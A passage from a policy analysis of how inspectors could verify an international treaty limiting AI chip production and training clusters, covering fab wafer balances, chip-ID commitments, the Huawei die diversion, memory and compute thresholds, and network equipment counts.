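Inspectors inside the fab would have better data, because the fab tests every die, but the fab's own staff produce those data. If a state wanted spare dies from a fab it controlled, staff could record working dies as failures and take them out with the scrap. Inspectors would have to retest a sample of the rejects and watch the fab destroy them.

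Cluster B is an exception because its operator needs whole wafers, so inspectors can count them without estimating yield. A fab normally sends its wafers to be tested and cut into dies, and a wafer-sized processor is hard to pass off as anything else. A few hundred missing wafers would still be a small share of TSMC's output, but a noticeable share of one customer's order.

### Tracking individual dies

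Inspectors could avoid the yield problem by checking off individual dies against a list. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya argues that TSMC almost certainly has such a list already. Modern processors carry an electronic chip ID (ECID), which the fab writes into the silicon when it tests the wafer, before packaging or shipment. The ID typically gives the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. Cankaya infers the list's existence from general practice, since the industry standard for these IDs dates from 2013 and a fab needs something similar to trace its own defects.

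An inspector can read the ID through test pins on the circuit board, using a standard adapter and without opening the chip. Changing the ID is much harder because the fab writes it by blowing tiny fuses, and nobody can reconnect a blown fuse. A cheat could corrupt the ID by blowing more fuses, but to write an ID of their choice, they would have to strip the package off each die and rebuild part of the circuit with a focused ion beam, which would be very slow for thousands of chips.

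Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to its list, so that nobody can change the list later without being detected. TSMC would put each chip's record through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes even slightly. It would then build a Merkle tree by hashing these fingerprints in pairs, hashing the results in pairs, and continuing until one fingerprint, the root, was left.

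After each batch of chips, TSMC would publish only the new root, which reveals neither the IDs nor their number. It could later prove that a chip was on the list by disclosing the chip's record and one fingerprint from each level of the tree (about 25 for a list of 20 million chips). TSMC would need to add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders could guess IDs made of lot numbers and coordinates and test their guesses.

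If the list matched a root published years earlier, an inspector would know that nobody had changed it in between. Inspectors with the full list could cross off every chip they found at declared sites, which would leave the IDs of the missing chips. Each ID could be traced to a production lot and, through TSMC's sales records, to a customer. A working chip that wasn't on the list would be evidence of unrecorded production.

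The commitment doesn't show where a chip went after leaving the fab, or that the original list was complete. To track chips after they leave the fab, Cankaya points to a scheme by Zhang and Guin (2019) in which each company signs the chip's ID when it hands the chip on. Cankaya considers a false original list far-fetched, because somebody would have had to pressure TSMC into secret production before governments had much reason to want it. This argument is fair for TSMC's past output but weaker for chips made after treaty talks begin, and for SMIC, which works closely with Huawei and depends on the Chinese state's support.

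Inspectors also have to confirm that a chip on the list is in the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Avellar and Grunewald (2026), describes a 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced missing servers with dummies that carried copied labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works, in addition to reading its labels.

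Reading the ID from the silicon would catch a dummy with a copied sticker, though a more elaborate dummy could contain a small circuit that returns a copied ID. A speed test would be harder to fake. Inspectors wouldn't have to test many chips. If 5 percent of the chips at a site were dummies, a random sample of 60 would include at least one dummy about 95 percent of the time.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique for verifying chip production gives enough protection. It proposes neutral third parties to do the checking, ways for companies to share data without exposing secrets, and the strictest assurance for the most critical chips. Tiering assurance this way would save inspectors a great deal of work, but a treaty that judged how critical a chip is by its HBM would put the dies for all three example clusters in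 a less strict tier.

### The dies that reached Huawei

In the largest known diversion of logic dies, Huawei got around American export controls that barred TSMC from making AI dies for it. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers through another company, Sophgo. This did not involve a gap in TSMC's accounts. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend processors. According to SemiAnalysis, this was enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one die each, and about 1.05 million 910Cs, which have two.

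TSMC had made these dies and shipped them to a paying customer, so a wafer balance that ended when the dies left the fab would have shown nothing missing. TSMC was wrong about who the dies were for. Inspectors would have to follow the dies to the machines that use them. The quantity here was about 30 times the number of chips in the largest version of cluster C.

Outside analysts also had trouble judging the scale. In October 2024, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reported that Huawei had secured thousands of wafers this way, which it called a low volume compared with SMIC's production. A wafer fits about 80 dies the size of the 910C's, so 2.9 million dies would need at least 36,000 wafers. The estimate of thousands was probably far too low, even though the diversion was already public.

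A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found dies made by TSMC. Chip IDs would have linked those dies to the lots that Sophgo ordered, but only once somebody had a processor to examine. To detect diversion sooner, a treaty could also let authorities pick chips at random and require the buyer to send them back at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald suggest this method and rate it as highly effective, though nobody has used it for export controls yet. Sophgo would have had difficulty returning dies that were already inside Huawei's products.

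This approach works less well for cluster A. Nvidia's chips reach many customers through a few large distributors and then a great many small resellers worldwide, and Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip's full paper trail. The die in cluster A's cards also goes into gaming cards, so it has far more buyers still.

### Tracing the chips already sold

When a treaty took effect, millions of AI chips would already be in use, and inspectors would need to know who had them. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well public information identifies the owners. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of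 the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Open research has therefore accounted for most of the stock, but the remainder is very large compared with a secret cluster. A million chips is about 34 times what the baseline needs for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Investigators would have to trace more than 99.98 percent of the total to leave fewer unexplained chips than the baseline needs for a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

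Epoch AI estimated total sales from company revenue, media reports and analysts' figures rather than by tracing individual chips, then divided these among the known owners and an "Other" category. The 20.2 million might therefore omit dies that a fab made secretly, or that a state packaged itself and never sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers who owns the chips but not who uses them, and most leading AI developers rent the chips they train on. Inspectors also can't tell from an owner's name which building to visit. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific facilities, although that project looked only for large ones.

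Governments could do much better than this because they can demand sales records and serial numbers. For cluster A, they would also need to include graphics cards, which would add many more owners to the list.

### China's spare logic dies

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that China could make far more logic dies than it had HBM for, an imbalance that would justify cluster C. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM. They noted that Chinese negotiators had asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but had not asked for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

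They considered graphics and low-power memory poor substitutes for HBM, unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei appears to have used a substitute anyway. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, half of them a new model, the 950PR, that probably has no HBM. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows its memory too far from the compute dies for HBM, and its bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second also suggests something closer to LPDDR. Epoch AI says the memory could also be a custom design between LPDDR and HBM. Of the other 750,000 processors, 240,000 would use Chinese HBM and the rest would use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled.

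The 950PR is therefore similar to the hypothetical chip in cluster C. It has about half the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic and about half its memory bandwidth, so on paper it should lose no more time waiting for memory than an H100 does. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 5,800 of these chips, less than 1 percent of the planned 2026 output, if the same ratio holds for 16-bit arithmetic and the operator reaches the baseline's 40 percent utilization.

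Reaching that utilization may be difficult. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's prompt. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend processors, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

China probably still has a large surplus of logic, but most of it is fab capacity that could make AI dies. Each Ascend 950 has two compute dies of about 400 square millimeters. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-processor example, a wafer yields about 50 working dies of that size, so the year's planned 950s would need about 3,500 wafers a month. This is around 6 percent of the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2026. SMIC uses much of the rest for phone processors and other companies' AI chips, such as Cambricon's. Huawei could cut its own phone production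 to free up more capacity, since other Chinese phone makers can still buy processors made at TSMC.

A wafer balance at SMIC would cover these dies whatever memory they later received. The 950PR and its HBM version, the 950DT, have the same compute die, so inspectors counting dies at the fab would catch both, while HBM records would reveal only the 950DT.

The surplus may shrink as CXMT makes more HBM. Epoch AI models its production rising from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no further processors without HBM, though those plans could change if memory stayed scarce. Putting more logic into each chip for the same amount of memory would also use more of SMIC's wafers, which could make logic the bottleneck.

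### Fabs outside the accounts

The wafer balance covers only the fabs that inspectors know about and can enter. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to become less certain as the amount of computing a treaty must control falls and simpler fabs become good enough. Even then, they argue, the fab would be easier to find than the cluster it supplied. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt production at fabs that inspectors can't track.

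Dependence on foreign equipment makes it even harder to build a fab in secret. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a US congressional committee that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. He said that with only Chinese tools, China could probably make chips no better than the 90-nanometer generation of 2004. McGuire was arguing for tighter export controls, but having so few suppliers should also make secret fabs easier to find, because inspectors could start from the manufacturers' sales records and ask to see each machine.

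A more realistic concern is a visible fab whose owner misdescribes what it makes. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings connected by an overhead wafer track. One makes advanced chips and is under American sanctions, while the other officially makes older kinds of chips and can import equipment much more freely. They also show satellite images of unsanctioned companies building next to sanctioned ones, and believe these companies belong to the same network. McGuire lists new SMIC fabs that officially work at 28 nanometers but, he says, appear to be developing more advanced processes. Satellites can find these buildings, but inspectors would have to go inside to learn which circuits the fabs print.

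Such a fab wouldn't need to divert much of its equipment. Suppose an immersion lithography scanner, the type SMIC uses for its advanced chips, exposes 200 wafers an hour and each wafer has to pass through it 60 times. Allowing for some downtime, one scanner could process about 2,000 wafers a month. Cluster C needs at most 1,200 wafers for a run of 10²⁵, which one scanner could expose in less than three weeks, although the fab would also need all the other machines in the process. McGuire reports that China bought 90 of these scanners in 2024 alone, or 70 percent of those ASML sold worldwide.

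An inventory of equipment would therefore have to account for every scanner, and ASML's service engineers could help. McGuire says China probably couldn't keep its scanners running without these engineers, so an operator with a hidden line would have to let foreign technicians in or learn to do the maintenance alone.

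## Recognising a training chip when its memory no longer marks it

A wafer record is useful only if inspectors know which dies to count. Scher and colleagues would look for HBM capacity and matrix circuits, but inspectors can't use HBM capacity inside a fab, because manufacturers attach the memory after the die leaves. At that stage the die has only a memory interface, which on a chip without HBM can look like the one on a graphics card or a laptop processor.

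If a training chip has no high-bandwidth memory, the remaining distinguishing feature is its matrix circuits, which gaming cards and recent phones also have. Scher and colleagues accept in their notes that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Inspectors could still use several properties to narrow the search.

| Mark | How an inspector would check it | Lawful chips that share it | Example clusters it would miss |
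|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | Time a large 16-bit matrix multiplication on a sample chip | Gaming and workstation cards, inference chips | None |
| Speed multiplied by precision | Repeat the test in every number format and take the highest product | The same chips, including some that only handle low precision | None |
| Matrix units | Read the design files, or strip a sample die and photograph its layers | Gaming cards, phone and laptop processors | None |
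| Die area | Measure a die, or count the dies on a wafer | Gaming chips, server processors, network switch chips | C, if its designer uses several small dies |
| Total accelerator memory | Query the chips and count the memory packages on their boards | Workstation cards, desktop computers with shared memory | The smallest version of B, if only on-chip memory counts |
| Chip-to-chip links | Find the high-speed connections on the die and test them with a second chip | Server processors, network chips | A, and probably B |
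| Advanced packaging | X-ray a sample, or follow the die to its packaging plant | Server processors built from several dies | A and B, and probably C |

Like HBM, packaging and special links are weak marks of a training chip because an operator can choose processors without them. Cluster A's cards communicate over PCI Express, which nearly every modern computer has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals to build limits into the links, including one to keep traffic outside an approved group of chips below 1 gigabyte per second. Chips with such limits do not exist yet, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative.

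Die area is the easiest feature to check at a fab. A wafer holds about 63 dies the size of the H100's but about 460 the size of the 137-square-millimeter phone processor in Epoch AI's example, so an inspector could rule out phone chips by looking at the wafer, but not server processors or gaming chips. A designer can also split one large die into several smaller ones, as Huawei did with the two 400-square-millimeter dies of its Ascend 950, so the size cutoff would have to be well below the H100's.

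Arithmetic speed is the property closest to what a treaty is meant to control, but testing a finished chip gives only a lower bound on its full speed, because manufacturers can limit the chip and unlock the rest later. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, a commercial product that turns on processor features after the sale. Inspectors would therefore need to compare the measured speed with the number of arithmetic units in the design.

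The draft treaty also uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by precision:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second × bits per number

The factor of 2 in TPP counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Its 8-bit speed is twice as high, so the TPP at 8 bits is almost the same. TPP also removes most of the inflation in advertised speeds. NVIDIA's 4-petaflop figure for the RTX PRO 6000 is a 4-bit speed with sparsity. Without sparsity the speed is 2 petaflops, which gives a TPP of about 8,000, close to the 8,064 calculated from the card's 16-bit speed.

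TPP is less reliable for unusual chips. The WSE-3 is as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so an inspector who tested only the 8-bit format would record half the chip's true score. A chip that handled only 4-bit or 8-bit integers could score as high as an H100 and still be poorly suited to training.

Inspectors could filter by die area, look for large arrays of matrix units in the remaining designs, and test the speed of finished samples. This would separate AI dies from phone processors but not from the largest gaming dies, because cluster A's cards use a gaming die. A speed cutoff for individual chips would also miss operators who combine many slower ones, a gap that Ansari notes in American export controls. Inspectors therefore have to count how many of these chips each operator has.

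### The covered chip cluster

Scher and colleagues would require operators to declare any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Those limits are 15,824 trillion operations per second and 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work together.

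The draft's examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building and a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips. Its definition of AI chips may also include hardware built for another purpose that someone could effectively repurpose, so it could cover gaming cards.

These limits are very low by past standards. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Even the largest versions of the three example clusters would have been exempt, measured by dense 16-bit speed.

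The memory limit is a recent addition. The original definition counted only computing capacity. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that this would let an operator put 50 A100s (an older NVIDIA chip) at one site and stay just below 16 H100-equivalents. Those A100s would have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. More memory lets each site hold a larger model, which makes it easier to spread a training run over many small sites.

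The treaty already prohibited such a network, but an inspector who found one site would have had to prove that it was working with the others. Under the memory limit, an undeclared site with more than 16 of those A100s breaks the rule by itself. Rahman's simulation suggests that an evader would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model.

### High-bandwidth memory or accelerator memory

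MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, announced in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the rule now covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The revised definition in the same post uses the term "accelerator memory" instead. Rahman recommends "an accelerator memory threshold of 1,280 GB HBM," which combines both terms.

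All the memory in A100s and H100s is HBM, so for those chips a limit on memory and a limit on HBM count the same thing. But a cluster of graphics cards has no HBM, so it could never cross a limit that counted only HBM, however large the cluster got.

The wording hardly matters for a cluster in one building, because even the smallest versions of the three example clusters, with 570 cards, 19 wafers and 290 chips, exceed the computing limit many times over. It matters when an operator divides the cluster among small sites, which is the problem the revision was supposed to solve. An operator could keep 31 of cluster A's faster cards, with almost 3,000 gigabytes of memory, at an undeclared site if only HBM counts, but at most 13 cards, with 1,248 gigabytes, if all accelerator memory counts.

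Rahman seems to use the narrower meaning, and argues that the limit would burden few lawful users, partly because rendering farms use GDDR instead of HBM and so fall well below it. That argument fails under the treaty's wording, because a studio that rendered films on 14 RTX PRO 6000 cards would have 1,344 gigabytes of accelerator memory and would have to register. A memory limit alone can exempt rendering farms or catch small sites full of graphics cards, but not both.

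An inspector trained on MIRI's summary could overlook a room of graphics cards that the treaty covers, even though the treaty text would presumably take precedence over a blog post. The final text should therefore state that GDDR, LPDDR and on-chip SRAM all count.

### Which limit a cluster reaches first

An H100 has about 81 gigabytes of memory for each petaflop of dense 16-bit speed. Both limits are multiples of the H100, so a cluster reaches the memory limit first if its chips have more memory per petaflop than an H100, and the computing limit first if they have less. The table shows how many chips it takes to exceed each limit when all accelerator memory counts toward the memory limit.

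| Chip | Memory | To exceed the memory limit | To exceed the computing limit | First limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB of HBM | 17 | 17 | Both together |
| A100 | 80 GB of HBM | 17 | 51 | Memory |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 24 GB of GDDR | 54 | 96 | Memory |
| RTX PRO 6000 (cluster A) | 96 GB of GDDR | 14 | 32–37 | Memory |
| WSE-3 (cluster B) | 44 GB of SRAM | 30 | 2 | Computing |
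| Groq's first chip | 230 MB of SRAM | About 5,600 | 85 | Computing |
| Cluster C's chip | Up to 1,024 GB of LPDDR | 2 | 17 | Memory |

The choice between "HBM" and "accelerator memory" therefore matters most for clusters A and C. If only HBM counted, an operator could have 16 of cluster C's chips at an undeclared site, with up to 16 terabytes of memory, almost 13 times the limit and about four times what the A100 loophole allowed.

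The result for the gaming card depends on how it keeps running totals, which the draft leaves open. NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 165 trillion operations per second with totals in 32-bit form, as is usual in training, and at 330 trillion with totals in 16-bit form. At the higher speed, 48 cards would be enough to exceed the computing limit, and they would reach it before the memory limit. The H100 is equally fast either way, so a treaty that used it as the unit would need to specify which form to assume for other chips.

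The memory limit hardly matters for chips that rely on SRAM. Groq rates its first chip at 188 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 85 of them exceed the computing limit with less than 20 gigabytes of memory in total. Chips with 230 megabytes of memory each would reach the memory limit first only if each performed fewer than about 3 trillion operations per second.

A single WSE-3 is harder to classify. By itself it is under both limits, but in training it also uses an external MemoryX unit with at least 1.5 terabytes. One wafer is a covered cluster if that counts as accelerator memory, which is unclear from the draft. The term can't include all the ordinary memory in a server. An eight-chip H100 server often has more than a terabyte for its main processors, so counting that memory would often make fewer than three servers a covered cluster, while the draft's example needs three. A workable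 test might be whether the memory stores weights, gradients or optimizer state during training. MemoryX would pass this test, but some GPU operators also move optimizer state into server memory to save space, so inspectors would have to know how the operator configured the machine.

### Chips from older factories

The draft defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometer process or better, and treats AI chips as a subset of them. Estimates of how many factories a monitor would have to watch usually count only those using much newer processes. Ansari, for example, reports that fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips below 14 nanometers as of 2023, and argues that this small number makes a chip registry easier to enforce.

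GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip with a 14-nanometer process, so a count of leading-edge wafers would omit it. On paper, the chip is about a fifth as fast as an H100. Someone who paired equally fast dies with graphics memory would need about 15,000 dies for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, at the baseline's 40 percent utilization. At the 48 working dies per wafer assumed for cluster A, that is about 320 wafers, not many more than cluster A could need from a modern fab. Groq's actual chip would be a much worse choice, because storing the run's 9.2 terabytes of working data would take 40,000 chips.

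Extending the wafer count to 28 nanometers would close this gap, but inspectors would have to enter many more fabs and sort through chips for cars, appliances and radios. Halting production would also become a less credible threat. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, in the worst case, governments could halt all AI chip production because only a handful of fabs and suppliers are involved. Stopping every 28-nanometer fab would also shut down much of the car and electronics industries.

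Inspectors could reduce costs by counting only the wafers that carry large dies. Most chips from older fabs are small, and inspectors could identify the exceptions from the photomasks, the patterned plates that a fab uses to print each layer. An operator could respond by designing smaller dies, but would then need many more of them. A die a quarter the size of Groq's would be about one twenty-first as fast as an H100, so the same training run would take about 61,000 of them. Chips made with older processes also use more energy per operation, which would make the cluster easier to find by its power use.

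### Whether to count consumer chips

Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and ordinary processors from their analysis, and leave open whether anyone could use them to break an agreement. One reason to exclude these chips from a treaty is that many methods for checking what a chip is doing rely on security features that older and general-purpose chips lack. Another reason is privacy. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They set their limit at 16 H100s partly because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual would exceed it by accident.

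The memory limit would cover some groups of ordinary computers that wouldn't be much use for training a large model. It would take 54 RTX 4090 cards to exceed the limit, which would cost around $86,000 at the launch price of about $1,600 each. An internet café with 54 computers that had these cards would be a covered cluster, because the definition counts chips in the same place even if nobody has networked them for a shared task. So would an office with 161 computers that had 8-gigabyte graphics cards. Apple has sold the Mac Studio, a desktop computer, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory shared by its main processor and graphics circuits, and three of those would exceed the limit.

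But excluding consumer chips by name would make the treaty easy to evade. A manufacturer could exempt cluster A's die from the treaty by selling it only in gaming cards. Operators could also add exempt consumer cards to a declared or smuggled stock of AI chips. Rahman cites work showing that one training run can combine different types of hardware.

The case for counting consumer GPUs may grow stronger with time. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better hardware and training methods that need less bandwidth could let these GPUs do work that now requires data-center chips. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. They write that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, which is one of their reasons for restricting AI research as well as hardware.

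Sales records would not be enough either. The draft asks governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. One RTX PRO 6000 is about half an H100-equivalent, so an operator who bought cards one at a time would stay below the threshold unless sellers added up each customer's purchases.

A better approach is to exempt small owners without exempting any type of chip. The memory limit could apply only to chips above a minimum speed, for example 100 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. This would exclude the Mac Studios and most office computers but still cover the RTX 4090 and all three example clusters. The internet café would still have to register, so a treaty might also set a higher limit for graphics cards, such as 200 in one building. Any version of cluster A at one site would exceed that limit. But an operator could divide the 5,700 cards needed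 for a 10²⁵ FLOP run among 29 unregistered buildings. The higher limit would therefore be safe only if training across that many buildings was impractical or easy to detect.

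## Counting switches, network cards and optical transceivers

Thousands of processors can train one model only if they exchange data quickly, so an operator has to buy network equipment as well, whatever memory the processors use. Network cards connect servers to the network, and switches pass data between them. Optical transceivers are small plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light and back at each end of a fiber. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that fast links between accelerators are important for verification because developers need them to train the most advanced models.

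### Short links and long links

Processors in the same server or rack communicate over short, very fast links. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) gives the example of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack, where each of the 72 GPUs has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. InfiniBand or Ethernet, the two standard kinds of data-center network, connects the racks. These longer links are much slower. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 400-gigabit InfiniBand port carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, about a ninth of what an H100 can send over NVLink.

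The short links are mostly copper and the long ones mostly fiber. Quinn explains in *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* that fast signals in a copper wire blur into one another over distance. An optical module avoids this but draws roughly a hundred times as much power as a one-meter copper cable, so operators use copper wherever the link is short enough.

Training puts a heavy load on the long links because the whole cluster has to combine its gradients after every step. The baseline cluster for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has 2,900 H100s and trains a model of 290 billion parameters. If the operator spreads each copy of the model over 128 chips and runs about 23 copies at once, each on different text, then each chip holds about 4.5 gigabytes of gradients, at two bytes per parameter. To average them with the other copies, each chip has to send about twice that.

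A 400-gigabit port can send those 9 gigabytes in about 0.2 seconds. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the arithmetic in each step takes about six seconds, so the exchange adds little time. Over a 10-gigabit link, the exchange would take about seven seconds, longer than the arithmetic. The cluster therefore needs a fast network unless the operator uses a training method in which the machines rarely exchange data.

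### The equipment in a fat tree

Most large GPU clusters use a fat tree, a network with several tiers of switches. A fat tree is non-blocking if every endpoint (here, a network port on a server) can send at full speed at the same time. In a non-blocking fat tree, each switch below the top tier has as many links going up as down.

Suppose every switch has k ports. A bottom switch connects to k/2 endpoints and k/2 middle switches. A group of k/2 bottom switches and k/2 middle switches, called a pod, therefore serves (k/2)² endpoints. Each top switch has one link to every pod, so there can be k pods. The totals are

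endpoints = k × (k/2)² = k³/4

switches = k × k + (k/2)² = 5k²/4

Three tiers of 64-port switches connect 65,536 endpoints using 5,120 switches, or about one switch for every 13 endpoints. Two tiers connect 2,048 endpoints using 96 switches. *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (2026) calculates that going above 65,536 endpoints requires a fourth tier, with 40 percent more switches and 50 percent more cables, and calls the cost prohibitive.

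A three-tier tree has three links per endpoint, one from the endpoint to a bottom switch and one at each of the two levels above. If every link is optical and has a transceiver at both ends, a three-tier tree needs six transceivers per endpoint and a two-tier tree needs four. Using copper between the server and its first switch removes two transceivers per endpoint in either case. Some modules carry two links, which reduces the count further.

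The switch formula matches a real design fairly closely. NADDOD's *Inside DeepSeek's 10,000 GPU Cluster* gives 1,320 switches for a three-tier network with 10,000 endpoints in NVIDIA's standard layout for A100s. The 500 switches in the bottom tier would serve 20 endpoints each, which implies 40-port switches. With 40 ports per switch, the formula gives 1,250 switches.

### Ways to buy less

NADDOD, which sells network equipment, reports that DeepSeek connected a similar number of A100s with far fewer switches, only 122. If each of those also had 40 ports, they had 4,880 ports in total, fewer than half the number of GPUs, so the GPUs must have shared ports. The A100 has HBM, but DeepSeek used the PCI Express version, which connects to its server in the same way as cluster A's cards. NADDOD says the cards reached about 83 percent of the performance of NVIDIA's standard version in matrix-multiplication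 benchmarks, which don't test the network.

Cluster A could probably share ports too. Its model fits in the memory of 96 cards, or 12 servers with eight cards each. If each server had one 400-gigabit port, the eight cards would have to send about 97 gigabytes through it at every step. That would take about two seconds, compared with six for the arithmetic. Even if the server couldn't do any of the sending during the arithmetic, the run would take only a third longer.

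An operator can also buy newer switches with more ports. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) assumes a switch with 102.4 terabits per second of capacity, which an operator can divide into 256 ports of 400 gigabits per second. Two tiers of these switches would serve 32,768 endpoints. The baseline cluster for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, with 29,000 H100s, would then need about 340 switches instead of 2,300. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek stayed at two tiers with ordinary 64-port switches by building eight separate networks and connecting each of the eight GPUs in a server to a different one. This design could serve up to 16,384 GPUs.

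Gradient exchange doesn't require a non-blocking network, because the chips can pass partial sums from neighbor to neighbor in a ring. *RailX* (2025) proposes connecting 65,536 chips through optical circuit switches, which redirect beams of light without reading the data. One half of the cluster could send to the other at only an eighth of the full rate, but *RailX* calculates that gradient exchange would still run at close to its best speed. Google's TPU v4 system already connects 4,096 chips with 48 optical circuit switches.

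### The example clusters

The table lists the equipment needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with 64-port switches. In the generous design, every processor has its own port and every link is optical. In the lean design, eight processors share a port, the tree has two tiers, and copper connects each server to its first switch. The lean numbers are optimistic because copper reaches only a few meters at these speeds, so the racks would have to stand close together.

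Cluster B is an exception in both designs. Data can enter or leave each wafer at 150 gigabytes per second, which would fill three 400-gigabit ports, so in the table each wafer has three ports and the network has two tiers throughout.

| Cluster | Ports, generous | Switches, generous | Transceivers, generous | Ports, lean | Switches, lean | Transceivers, lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (H100) | 2,900 | 230 | 17,000 | 360 | 17 | 730 |
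| A (graphics cards) | 5,700–13,000 | 450–1,000 | 34,000–78,000 | 710–1,600 | 33–76 | 1,400–3,300 |
| B (wafer-sized processors) | 570–1,400 | 27–65 | 2,300–5,500 | 570–1,400 | 27–65 | 1,100–2,800 |
| C (large die, ordinary memory) | 2,900–9,000 | 230–700 | 17,000–54,000 | 360–1,100 | 17–53 | 730–2,300 |

The number of transceivers depends more on the network design than on the processor. Cluster A needs two to four times as many transceivers as the baseline when both use the same design, but it needs about 24 times as many in the generous design as in the lean one. A monitor who found a shipment of 3,000 transceivers therefore couldn't tell whether it was for 500 processors or 12,000.

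### Does less memory mean more network equipment?

Clusters A and C may need more network equipment than a cluster with HBM, but only because they need more chips to do the arithmetic. Their chips hold more data than an H100, though they move it more slowly, so a shortage of memory doesn't force these clusters to split the model into more pieces.

The expectation is right for chips with very little memory of any kind. Chips that split a layer of a model between them have to combine their partial results several times per layer. Doubling the number of chips halves the arithmetic each one does, but each still sends about as much data, so its link has to be twice as fast to keep the chip busy.

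For example, a model with 90 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, has about 290 billion parameters. At 40 percent utilization, each H100 has to send about 38 gigabytes per second if eight of them share each layer. If 64 share it, each has to send about 340 gigabytes per second, nearly seven times what a 400-gigabit port can carry. An operator can avoid most of this traffic by giving each small group of chips whole layers to work on, so that the groups exchange only the activations that pass from one layer to the next. That isn't possible with Groq's first chip, because a single layer of this model, with its gradients and optimizer state, takes about 52 gigabytes, which would fill more than 220 of those chips.

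Wafer-sized processors have the opposite effect, because much of the traffic that would otherwise need cables stays on the silicon. *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects* (2026) compares a fat-tree network with a hypothetical wafer that carries data between its processors as light. To give each GPU 1.5 terabytes per second, the fat tree would need 15 ports, 45 cables and 90 transceivers per GPU. The wafer would need 14 fibers for each GPU-sized area and no cables for traffic within the wafer. In simulation, the wafer trained one model within 3 percent of the speed of an ideal fat tree.

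Cerebras's wafers use electrical wiring, so those numbers don't apply directly. Still, cluster B has only a fifth to a half of the baseline's total port capacity. It may also need fewer switches than the table shows, because the upper tiers need fewer links when SwarmX units copy the weights on their way to the wafers. These units are servers, so an inspector who looked only for switches could miss them.

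### Who makes the equipment

Many more companies make transceivers than make HBM. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) ranks two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, first and second by revenue from data-center optics, and the American company Coherent third. Li's Chinese business news article *从光模块到光传输，AI竞赛为何离不开中国供应链？* (2026) reports that seven of the ten largest transceiver makers are Chinese.

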